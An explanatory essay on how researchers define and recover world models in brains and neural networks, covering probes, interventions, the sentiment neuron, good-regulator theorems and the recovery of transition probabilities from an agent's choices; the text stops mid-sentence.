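# Extracting World Models from Biological and Artificial Systems

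## What a hidden world model is and why people try to recover it

A world model is something inside an animal or a machine that corresponds to the structure of its surroundings, such as the layout of a room or how a cup falls when pushed off a table. Engineers sometimes build such a model into a machine, but animals and trained programs often behave as though they have one even when nobody has built it in. Researchers in neuroscience, psychology and machine learning have developed methods for finding out whether a model is there and what it contains.

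*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner controlled by a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs commands to the wheel motors. Even if nobody gave the network a floor plan, it may compute intermediate numbers that represent the robot's position on one, the direction it is facing and its distance from the sofa.

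### The vocabulary

The *state* is how the world is at a given moment, including where the robot is, which way it faces, and where the furniture is. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as turning left. An *observation* is what the camera records, which usually doesn't reveal the full state because one table leg looks much like another.

The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes it as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), slightly shortened here, where s is the state, a the action and t the time step. On bare floor, driving forward almost always moves the robot half a metre. On a rug the wheels may slip, so the probability is spread over several places. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action, π(aₜ | hₜ, g), where h is the history of everything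 it has observed and done so far and g is its task. The transition function describes how the room actually responds to the robot's actions. A world model, if the robot has one, is inside the robot, like the policy, and can predict those responses wrongly.

A neural network computes in *layers*, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones for the next. The numbers between input and output are the network's *activations*. Many current networks, including the language models behind chatbots, are *transformers*. A transformer cuts its input into *tokens*, such as fragments of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. This complicates experiments because, as Li and colleagues point out, several layers may read from and write to the same stored model, so changing it at one layer may not be enough.

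To look for the dot on the floor plan, an investigator can train a *probe*. She records activations and the robot's actual position as it drives around, then fits a simple function, usually a linear one, that predicts position from activations. If the probe also works on new drives, the activations carry information about position. To test whether the motors depend on that information, she needs an *intervention*. She alters the activations so that the probe reads "by the door" while the robot is by the window, then watches whether the robot steers as it would from the door.

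### Two distinctions

People use "world model" to mean two different things. A *state representation* encodes how the world is now, which for the vacuum is the dot. A *predictive world model* encodes how the world changes, including where the dot would go if the left wheel turned. A robot could have an accurate dot without a predictive model if its policy were just a list of which way to turn at each spot.

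Li and colleagues consider only the state and leave the effects of actions to future work. Zhu's broad definition includes both, but distinguishes models that learn by passively watching from models that predict how the environment responds to actions. A network trained only on film from the vacuum's camera might learn that the picture usually swings after a sofa looms close, without learning that the wheels cause the swing. Zhu also complains that people apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and much else. Some people who disagree over whether a system "has a world model" probably mean different things by the term.

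The other distinction is where the model came from. In model-based reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward, using a model to plan), the designers either supply the model or include a module to learn it, so they know where it is. An *emergent* model is one that a network develops while being trained for something else, without anyone designing it.

Li and colleagues take their main example from 2017, when Radford and co-workers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Although nobody had asked the network about feelings, the group found a single neuron whose activation tracked the reviewer's mood as well as the best purpose-built methods of the day. The network wrote unfavourable text when they held the neuron at zero and favourable text when they held it at one. The neuron is a very small world model that nobody designed, and researchers had to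 look inside the network to find it. A later paper questioned how much the neuron contributes to the network's predictions, though Li and colleagues find that paper's results unclear.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than artificial intelligence. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thinking is a kind of modelling. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations of various frequencies to trace the height of the tide. Although the machine looks nothing like the sea, Craik considered it a model because it has a similar "relation-structure", meaning that it works the way the tide works in the respects that matter at the time.

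Craik suggested that the nervous system models the world in three steps. The senses translate outside events into neural patterns, those patterns interact to produce others, and the organism translates the result back into action. An engineer can then test a bridge in thought instead of building it and sending a train across. Craik's "small-scale model" includes the organism's own possible actions as well as external reality, so it can predict events as well as represent the present. He acknowledged that the physiological evidence was scanty and that any model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates.

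Five years later the American psychologist Edward Tolman published "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", which argued that rats learn something like a map of a maze and not merely a string of turns. Many philosophers and psychologists treat it as a break with behaviourism, the school that explained behaviour through learned links between stimulus and response. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues instead that Tolman was reopening an argument among behaviourists, and that later readers have projected their own psychology onto him.

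Engineers approached the subject through control. A regulator, such as an autopilot, has to hold some quantity steady against disturbances. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that the simplest good regulator must be a model of the thing it regulates. This slogan became better known than the theorem behind it, and Li and colleagues think the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

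Research on movement uses similar terms. The 2021 review *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* defines a *forward model* as one that receives a copy of a motor command and predicts the sensations the movement will cause. An *inverse model* takes a desired movement and computes the command that would produce it.

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *An internal model for sensorimotor integration*, looked for such a model in people. Participants moved a hand in the dark, under forces that the experimenters imposed, and then estimated where it had ended up. The researchers concluded from the way the errors developed over time that the brain simulates the body's movements. In an earlier paper, Wolpert and colleagues fitted a Kalman filter to such data. The filter is an explicit estimator that keeps updating a guess about the arm from the outgoing command and the felt position of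 the limb. They argued that only a combination of the two could fully account for the results. This inference from behaviour is only as good as the list of rival explanations they considered, and it doesn't show where in the brain the estimate is made.

Learned world models in machine learning date from about 1990. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Deep Learning*, recalls a design he published that year with two recurrent networks, which carry a memory of earlier inputs. A controller chooses actions, and a model learns to predict their consequences. The controller uses the model to plan several steps ahead, selecting the actions with the highest predicted reward. In another version, the controller was rewarded for the model's prediction errors, which made it explore. But it could get stuck in front of a television showing white noise, and a year later Schmidhuber rewarded it for the model's improvement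 instead.

His retrospective is a claim to priority as well as a history, but Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, also had a network learn a model of an unknown environment by interacting with it. They planned by using a chain of such models to adjust a proposed sequence of actions, and tried the method on a robot task and on balancing a pole.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, revived the idea with an agent in three parts, which learned to drive in a simple racing game:

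| Part | What it does | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Compresses each frame into 32 numbers | 4,348,547 |
| Memory | Predicts the next 32 numbers, given the action | 422,368 |
| Controller | Picks the action by a linear rule | 867 |

They trained the vision and memory parts on 10,000 drives with random actions and no information about reward. A controller that received only the vision code wobbled, missed sharp corners and scored 632 on average. When it also received the memory part's internal state, its average rose to 906, just over the 900 needed to solve the game, and its scores varied far less between tracks.

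Part of the gap may reflect the value of prediction over a representation of the state alone. But some of it could come from a better picture of the present, because the memory part also carries traces of earlier frames, and a single frame does not show how fast the car is going. Ha and Schmidhuber stress that the driver never planned ahead or rolled out imagined futures. For a second game, about dodging fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions and then moved it to the real game.

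This is as clear an example of a built-in model as any, but Li and colleagues note that a network of this kind does not necessarily contain a world model in their sense. Its designers called a module "the world model" because its job is to predict frames. We still don't know whether anything inside the module corresponds to the track and the car, just as we don't know the equivalent for the vacuum.

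### The case against models

Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, thought it was a mistake to build AI that reasoned over symbolic descriptions of its surroundings. "The world is its own best model", he wrote, because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The system needs to sense it appropriately and often enough. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* gives the example of SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that answered questions about blocks on a tabletop. Handcrafted models like SHRDLU's could not cope with more realistic settings.

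Brooks supported his argument with robots. One of them, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a push away from the obstacle, added up the pushes and moved accordingly. Two others, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars, each with four one-bit infrared sensors and a control program that fit on one chip of 256 logic gates. They avoided obstacles, wandered about and chased moving things. The cars had no goal and no idea of where the thing they were chasing was heading, though someone watching could easily have credited them with both.

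A system can behave as if it has a world model without having one. A robot vacuum that turns away from whatever it bumps into will eventually cover most of a room without tracking its position on a map, though its owner may be convinced that it knows the way. People now suspect something similar of large neural networks. Quanta Magazine describes the alternative to a world model as "bags of heuristics", many disconnected rules of thumb that give good answers in familiar cases but do not form a consistent whole.

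Brooks's slogan does not rule out the need for models altogether, though. A robot can sense the room as it is, but it cannot sense a bridge that nobody has built, which is what Craik's engineer wants to know about. Brooks was also arguing about what engineers should build into a robot, so his argument does not establish what a system will learn in training without being told to. And he used some representation himself, since he describes Allen's imaginary pushes as the robot's "internal representation".

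### Why anyone wants to recover one

Someone who only wants a clean floor doesn't need to know how a robot vacuum works, as long as the room stays the same. But if the sofa is moved, a robot that steers by a floor plan should go around it once it has corrected the plan, while a robot that runs on habits may keep pushing against it. Both did equally well the day before, so we can't tell them apart by that day's scores. Li and colleagues argue more generally that the crucial question is often whether good performance will carry over to inputs unlike the ones tested. They think the heated debates in this area are really about how systems work.

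A recovered model also helps people distinguish what a system has learned from what it does. If the vacuum drives off the top of the stairs, the network may never have encoded the edge, or it may have encoded the edge but the policy didn't use it. These two faults cause the same accident but need different repairs. Quanta Magazine reports similar hopes for AI in general, including fewer hallucinations (confident false statements) and systems whose workings people can interpret.

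Some people try to recover a world model to learn about the system it represents. Kelvin's machine was built from an existing theory of tides. A network trained only on tide records might come to encode the same component oscillations, and anyone who extracted them would learn something about the sea. Where no theory exists yet, such a finding would be a discovery, but it would need to be checked against new evidence, because a network can also predict well from accidental patterns in its data.

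Others want to compare the minds of humans, animals and AI systems. A team led by Ilka Diester at the University of Freiburg has published a formal description of internal world models that is meant to cover all three. It pairs an individual's experience at a given moment with the state of its brain, or with the activity of its nodes if it is a neural network, and describes the probability of moving from one pair to the next. Part of the motive is medical, because researchers suspect that faulty world models underlie some cases of depression and schizophrenia.

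### What an investigator can get at

How well an investigator can recover a world model depends on the kind of access she has to the system. The vacuum's owner can observe only its *choices*. She can work out which beliefs about the room would make those choices sensible, but she also has to guess the robot's goal. If it never enters the hall, it may encode the hall as blocked, or it may have a setting that rules the hall out. Some systems also produce *outputs* that carry more information than a choice. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an investigator can collect those probabilities for as many inputs as she likes.

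Anyone who has the network's files can read every one of its activations exactly. With brains, investigators have only recordings. Electrodes and calcium imaging pick up some of the many neurons, and a scanner shows activity across whole regions without resolving single cells. The rarest kind of access is the ability to intervene. In a network, an investigator can overwrite a handful of activations, run the same camera image through again, and then put everything back exactly as it was, which nobody can do with a rat.

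## Deciding what would count as a world model

An investigator who can read and overwrite every activation in a network still has to decide what would count as a world model. A loose enough standard would count even a thermostat as having one. Li and colleagues offer a standard for neural networks that she can check one condition at a time. They use "world model" to mean a state representation, which for the robot vacuum is the dot on the floor plan.

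### Two routes to the floor plan

The definition starts from the world, W, here the living room and everything in it. The camera turns the room into image data, X, by a process that Li and colleagues write as a function α. The network turns each image into motor commands, Y. The investigator splits the network at some layer. The first part, f₁, turns images into activations, Z, and the second part, f₂, turns those activations into commands.

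The model, M, is the floor plan with its dot, and the investigator can get to it in two ways. She can walk into the room with a tape measure and mark the robot's position on the plan, which amounts to a function φ from the world to the model. Or she can take the activations and apply a function g, which is what a probe does. The network contains the model if both routes lead to the same dot for every state w of the room:

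φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Real networks rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so Li and colleagues accept an approximation that is good enough for the context. They think it reasonable to treat a g that does significantly better than chance, even if it is far from perfect, as evidence that a network has done more than memorise surface statistics. But a rough match only supports the claim that a world model explains part of the network's behaviour, and rules of thumb may explain the rest.

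Without some limit on g, every network would pass, because an investigator could pick any function and call its output the model. g could even be a complete vision system that works out the robot's position from activations that hold little more than a scrambled camera image. This would show that the image contains the position and that the network hasn't destroyed it, but g, rather than the network, would have computed the position. Li and colleagues therefore require the investigator to choose g from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear functions or the value of a single neuron.

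The function φ has to be simple too. Nobody can define a living room mathematically, so they settle for functions a person can understand, which in practice often means asking people to label examples. They admit this is vague.

Even a linear g can be too powerful. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts the next tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Suppose the program's internal state is a long list of zeros with a single 1 marking the matching row. A linear function can assign any board to any row, so it can read out the board without error, but only by acting as a second lookup table. Li and colleagues borrow a check from earlier work on probes, which replaces f₁ with a random function and tests whether an equally simple g still works. In this example, an equally simple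 g would work just as well if the rows were in a random order, so the success of the original g is no evidence about the program.

### Ruling out the trivial cases

Li and colleagues call a model *learned* if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition as well. Pieces never move once placed, so a linear function of the list of moves gives the board, and a network that receives the moves does not count as having learned a model just because it encodes the board.

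Word statistics are a less obvious case. Simple counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear version of some geographical facts. Many language systems assign each word a list of numbers, and researchers have found that the difference between a country's list and its capital's is roughly the same for many countries. The paper introducing GloVe, one of these systems, included linear summaries of the raw counts as a baseline, and Li and colleagues describe them as remarkably close to GloVe itself. The baselines use only the few dimensions along which the counts vary most, which matters because the raw counts have so many dimensions that some linear function of them would fit almost anything. A linear map of the world's cities inside a language model might therefore have already been in the data.

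Their other warning comes from a theorem by Floris Takens. If a system's state takes n numbers to describe and an observer sees only one number at each moment, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive observations are enough to reconstruct the state, up to a smooth distortion. A pendulum's state is two numbers, its angle and its velocity, so five successive angles are enough to determine both. Finding both numbers in the activations of a network trained only on angles may therefore show only that the network kept its last five inputs.

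A model is *emergent*, in their sense, if no equally simple function can read it from the output. A network whose task is to rate the mood of a review will almost inevitably encode mood internally, so finding that encoding should not impress anyone. Other researchers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

A model could pass all of this and still do nothing. Suppose one half of the activations holds the dot, while f₂ reads only the other half. A probe would find the dot, but the dot would have no effect on the wheels. To define a *causal* model, Li and colleagues pick out some aspect of the output, A, such as whether the robot turns left or right, and a function h that extracts it. The model is causal if some function φ₂ predicts that aspect from the model alone:

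h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

The aspect has to vary, because otherwise a robot that always turned left would pass. They add that it also makes sense to test the equation on activations that no input would produce. If both halves of the activations carry the robot's position but f₂ doesn't use the half with the probe on it, the two sides of the equation will still agree on every ordinary drive. They will disagree only when the investigator changes one half and leaves the other alone.

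A world model is *causally complete* if it determines the whole output, not just one aspect of it. Li and colleagues think this may be possible for small artificial tasks such as modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They don't expect anyone to find a causally complete model in ChatGPT.

They speculate that for general-purpose systems we can hope at most for a *local* model, one that holds for only some states of the world. Their example is a language model that an earlier team tuned on English descriptions of actions in a small, restricted setting. Its activations encoded the situation that resulted from the actions, but there was no evidence that this encoding helped explain how the model handled other text.

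### The sentiment neuron, condition by condition

The neuron that Radford and co-workers found in a network trained on Amazon reviews fits the same scheme as the vacuum:

| Part of the definition | Robot vacuum | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| World, W | The living room | Reviewers and their emotions |
| Data, X | Camera images | The text of the review |
| Model, M | The dot on the floor plan | The reviewer's mood |
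| Direct route, φ | Measuring the robot's position | People labelling the mood |
| Readout, g | A linear function of the activations | The value of one neuron |
| Output, Y | Motor commands | The next character |
| Aspect of the output, A | Which way the robot turns | The mood of the text it writes |

It meets the basic definition easily. The neuron's value agrees well with people's labels, and g could hardly be simpler.

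Whether the network *learned* the model depends on what counts as equally simple. Reading one neuron is most like reading one character of the review, and no single character reveals the mood, so by that standard the network learned the model. But counting words such as "love" and "terrible" is also fairly simple, and it would probably predict the mood fairly well.

The model is emergent because the network outputs only probabilities for the next character, which may not reveal the reviewer's mood. After "th", for example, an "e" is likely whether the reviewer is delighted or furious. The model is also causal, because fixing the neuron's value changed the mood of the text the network wrote. The output in this test has to be a run of characters, since people need a passage to judge mood. The model isn't causally complete, because we can't determine the next letter just from knowing that a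 reviewer is angry. The safest claim is a local one, because the evidence concerns reviews.

### Predicting what actions do

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use the term for a predictive world model, and they explicitly set it apart from a representation of the state alone. For them, a world model is any approximation P̂ of the transition function P whose error stays within a bound ε:

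|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

A robot vacuum that tracks its position perfectly without encoding anything about where its wheels will take it could meet Li and colleagues' criterion but would fail this one.

The choice of ε matters. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a bound of 1 admits every model. Even a small bound can allow a serious mistake. If driving along the landing sends the robot down the stairs one time in a hundred, a model that treats the fall as impossible is off by only 0.01. Richens and colleagues point out that the relative error can be very large for rare events like this, and that a suboptimal agent need not have learned about them.

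They also have no equivalent of a simple g and don't use activations, because they prove that the model can be worked out from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent. The same procedure works in every environment that meets their assumptions, so it cannot contain facts about one particular room. This is a good safeguard against the investigator building the answer into the procedure. But the proof shows only that the agent's policy carries the information, not that the agent consults a model when it chooses.

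### Treating the same state in the same way

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds, such as board games, that have a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A sequence model recovers such a world if, after any valid sequence of moves, the continuations it allows are exactly the legal ones. The model must therefore allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state, and different sets of continuations after any two that lead to different states.

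The difference may appear only after many moves, though. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which the players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, will make a legal next move in more than 99% of positions, because almost no position has a full column. Anyone who checked one move at a time would think the program had learned the game almost perfectly.

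By this standard the tic-tac-toe table has a perfect world model. Li and colleagues cite the paper as an example of the approach they reject, because they don't accept that perfect accuracy implies a model. I think the behavioural criterion is enough for deciding whether the program will ever make an illegal move, since a complete table never will. But the table is useless if the rules change slightly, and people who ask whether a system has a model are usually worried about that kind of failure.

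A later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), partly addresses this worry by looking at how a trained model generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. If it has the world model in question, it should tend to give the same answer to two inputs that share a state, and usually different answers to inputs that don't. The table would fail this test, because what it stored about one sequence of moves would not carry over to another sequence that ends on the same board.

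They also point out that probes may find several different descriptions of the state in the same activations but cannot show which one the network uses. Li and colleagues' causal condition is meant to address this, but an investigator has to test it separately for each description she can think of.

### Correspondence that a system exploits

Philosophers have argued about a similar question for decades, mostly about minds. Many start from *structural correspondence*, a way of pairing parts of a system with things in the world so that relations among the parts mirror relations among the things. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. For example, each "place cell" in a rat's hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation, fires mainly when the rat is in one location, and cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other strongly. How strongly the cells excite each other therefore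 mirrors how close their places are.

But structural correspondences are everywhere. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a system represents something through a structural correspondence only if it *exploits* that correspondence. Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams divides exploitation into two requirements.

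One requirement is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing has to respond to the relation inside the system. Shea gives an example that fails this requirement: neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their hues might happen to mirror something in the animal's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to hue. Williams offers a more promising case from an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that some language models get from a country to its capital by adding a particular vector to their activations. When the researchers added the vector that leads from Poland to Warsaw where the model was about to name China, it pushed the model towards Beijing. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is more complicated than this.

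The requirement concerns relations *between* activations, so it is stricter than the causal condition of Li and colleagues. Holding the sentiment neuron at zero or one shows that its value has a causal effect, but a single value that works like a gauge does not obviously represent relations the way a map does.

The other requirement is success relevance: the correspondence has to help the system succeed at its task. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies. To apply this requirement, we need to know what the task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone has heard the news. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people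 write.

Williams uses a network's training history to decide what it represents. Training on next-token prediction alone rewards probable text, while further training on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness also rewards true answers. On this view, even someone with complete access to a network's files might be unable to say what it represents if she didn't know how its developers trained it.

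This approach also gives a clearer way to address the worry about word statistics. Australia probably appears more often with Sydney than with its capital, and Nigeria with Lagos. An experimenter could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the common word pairings, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. Chen and co-workers did part of this in 2023. When they shifted activations away from a city's true coordinates, the models got worse at naming the country it was in. But they did not test an adjustment toward common word pairings, and they scored the answers against the facts. Both models had been trained only to predict the next token, so in Williams's view their performance should be judged by whether they produce probable text.

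Artiga (2026) argues that, on any interpretation, it is unclear whether structural representation can play the theoretical role that recent work gives it. Morgan (2014), in *Representations gone mental*, objects that structural representations occur even in plants and so cannot be distinctively mental. Morgan's objection matters less to someone who only wants to recover a model, since a plant may well have one, but it is a good reason not to treat passing this test as evidence of thought.

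### One description for brains and machines

The formal description by Diester's team pairs experiences with states of a brain or network. According to the University of Freiburg, the experiences make up a *task space* and the internal states a *neural space*, which for a brain covers every level from molecules to single neurons to whole regions. The pairs form a third space, the *conceptual space*, in which the individual moves from one pair to the next. For a rat in a maze, one pair might join the experience of standing at a fork with the firing pattern in its hippocampus at that moment.

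This includes change over time, which Li and colleagues leave out, and it lets researchers compare a rat with a network even though no neuron in one matches a node in the other. But it seems more useful as a common notation than as a test, because it has no equivalent of the requirements that g be simple and that the system use what it encodes. Any system with an inside and an outside will have such pairs, including a thermostat, whose pairs would be very orderly.

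### Four systems, four criteria

The criteria give different results even for very simple systems. A *lookup table* lists every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves with the resulting board and the legal next moves. A *thermostat* has a metal strip that bends with the temperature and switches on the heating when the room is too cold. A *map reader* is a robot vacuum that receives a correct floor plan with its current position marked, and always heads for the nearest dirty patch on the plan. A *planner* is a robot vacuum that has learned from its camera and its own movements where each action leads, and compares possible routes before it sets off.

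The thermostat and the map reader both fail the "learned" condition, because the temperature and the position are given in the input. This is the right verdict for someone studying what training produces, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what steers the map reader, which is plainly the plan. The hardest question is whether the thermostat exploits a structural correspondence. The strip's curvatures are in the same order as the temperatures, and the heating depends on the curvature. But the switch only compares the current curvature with one set point, and philosophers could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as exploiting the correspondence.

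| System | Simple readout of the state | Approximate transition function | Same state, same continuations | Exploited correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No: the readout would be a second table | Yes, with no error | Yes | No: relations between rows play no part |
| Thermostat | Causal, but not learned | No | Partly: it treats all temperatures below the set point alike | Disputable |
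| Map reader | Causal, but not learned | No: it doesn't predict where a move leads | Yes | Yes |
| Planner | Yes, if a simple function can read its position and changing that position changes its route | Yes, if its errors are small enough | Yes, if it treats a spot alike however it got there | Yes, if its routes succeed because the model matches the room |

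## Recovering an artificial agent's model from its choices

If nothing could perform well without a world model, an investigator who sees only a robot's behavior could infer from its good performance that it has one. Researchers have been trying to prove some version of this requirement since at least 1970, and the most recent proofs also give a procedure for working out what the model contains. The model in those proofs is predictive and approximates the transition function.

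### Older claims that control requires a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in a system. The event and the response together determine the outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant. The bird and the wind supply the events, the hunter responds, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They counted a regulator as successful if its outcomes had the lowest possible *entropy*, a measure of how much they vary.

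The proof is short. Suppose the regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. If it used the response with the more common outcome more often, its outcomes would vary less, so it can't have been optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep one and drop the rest without doing worse. This leaves a fixed rule that assigns one response to each event, which Conant and Ashby called a model of the system. They concluded that a brain, if it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

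The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. As Richens and colleagues point out, a regulator's rule can assign the same response to every event. If keeping a valve shut holds a tank at one level whatever the pressure in the pipe, the simplest optimal regulator keeps it shut, and studying that regulator would reveal nothing about the pressure. The measure of success is also strange, because it depends only on how little the outcomes vary, so a hunter who misses every bird would score perfectly. Conant and Ashby admitted that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, although they thought these were all unnecessarily complex.

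Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, gives a condition under which the best minimal regulator must build an internal model. The condition relies on an information bottleneck, which limits how much information can reach the regulator's decision. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model, which is a weaker claim than that the agent contains one.

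The internal model principle of Francis and Wonham is a separate result from control theory. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explainer, gives the usual short version, that anything that regulates by feedback must contain a dynamic model of its surroundings, but warns that every word of the standard wording needs qualification. A dynamic model describes how the environment changes over time, which Conant and Ashby's rule doesn't do. But the principle is about regulation by feedback, and it doesn't settle what an agent must learn to pursue many different goals.

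According to Richens and colleagues, Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model, one that includes what causes what. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on at the same time. A robot vacuum can plan around them if it knows how likely they are to come on. If somebody might unplug the lamp, it also needs to know whether the lamp controls the fan. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

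### An agent that accepts many goals

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities stay the same over time and depend only on the present state and action. The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. A tidy living room roughly meets these conditions, but a staircase breaks them, because a robot that has fallen down it can't climb back up. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible accidents, even though the robot's owner would most like to know about those.

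A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as getting to the kitchen at some point and then switching on the dishwasher at the next step. Its *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives, in which case its depth is that of the longest alternative. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer, and it does best by attempting whichever is more likely to work.

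The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy on any goal up to depth n:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy succeeds)

If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time. This condition requires only that the agent be competent, which an investigator can measure, and not that it be rational.

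### The point where the agent switches

Suppose the robot's wheels slip with probability 0.3 when it drives forward from a certain spot on the rug, but the investigator doesn't know this number. She gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: drive forward first and then slip at most r times in ten tries from that spot, or turn left first and then slip more than r times. The robot returns to the spot between tries. It can't influence the slips, so its only real decision is which alternative to attempt, and its first move shows which one it chose. The investigator can therefore note that move without watching the ten tries, then start again with a different r.

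| r | Chance of at most r slips | Chance of more than r slips | A perfect robot's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Turn left |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Turn left |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Drive forward |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Drive forward |

A perfect robot switches at r = 3, which is also the average number of slips in ten tries. Richens and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of tries, which gives an estimated slip probability of (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. The investigator can repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state to recover the whole transition function.

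A mediocre robot's choices reveal just as much here, provided its failure rate is below 0.38. Switching at r = 2 would give it a 0.38 chance of success, compared with 0.62 for the best policy, and a robot with that failure rate can't fall so far short. It therefore has to switch at exactly r = 3.

The general error bound follows from the same reasoning. In m tries, the number of slips has an average of mP and a standard deviation of √(mP(1 − P)), where P is the true probability. If the agent switched far from the average, it would be passing up an alternative that was much likelier to succeed. A failure rate of δ lets the switching point lie at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations away. Each try takes two sub-goals (get back to the spot and drive forward, then slip or don't), and the first move adds one more, so m tries make a goal of depth n = 2m + 1. In terms of depth, the estimate P̂ satisfies

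|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Ten tries give a goal depth of 21, and for a perfect robot the bound is then 0.145. Four times as many tries would halve the bound. The proof divides the switching point by the number of tries without subtracting the half, which happens to give exactly 0.3 here. Even an agent that fails often must reveal an accurate model through its choices if its failure rate on very deep goals stays below some limit less than 1.

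Agents with only one-step goals need to know less about their environment. If the robot's goal is to be on bare floor after its next move, it needs to know which move is most likely to get it there, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even an optimal agent of this kind do not constrain any transition probability. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices are consistent with every value from 0 to 1. Agents like Brooks's toy cars, which reacted to whatever was in front of them and had no further aims, may therefore not need to know these probabilities.

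### Trying the procedure on an agent

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. They then gave the agents simpler goals than those in the proof, each offering a choice between a run of successes of one length and a run of failures of another.

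At a depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Across agents, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth they could handle with an average failure rate of 0.04. All of the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still worked, apparently because they did well on average.

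Deeper questions reduced the error only up to a point. For the most experienced agents, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, but was still 0.031 at depth 600. These agents had tried each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average, so most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own models.

The researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment was a fair test of whether the procedure can recover an existing model. It is not evidence that an agent without a built-in model will develop one. The only support for that claim is the proof.

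### Checking one transition at a time

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent that responds only to its goal and the present state can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit as its goals get deeper. If it achieves something 90% as often as the best policy, it will do so seven times in a row at most 48% as often. In the 2025 bound, deeper goals can compensate for a higher failure rate, but a real agent's failure rate also rises with depth.

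Lu and colleagues therefore certify single transitions. A robot might have a good model of the rug and a poor one of the hall, which won't matter on a route that avoids the hall. Their goals offer a choice between exactly r slips and exactly r + 1. In the rug example, exactly 3 slips has a chance of 0.27, against 0.23 for 2 and 0.20 for 4. A perfect robot therefore prefers 3 to 2 and also prefers 3 to 4. These two choices put the probability between 3/11 and 4/11, and the estimate is the midpoint, (3 + 0.5)/11 = 0.318. With m tries, and δ below one half, the error is at most

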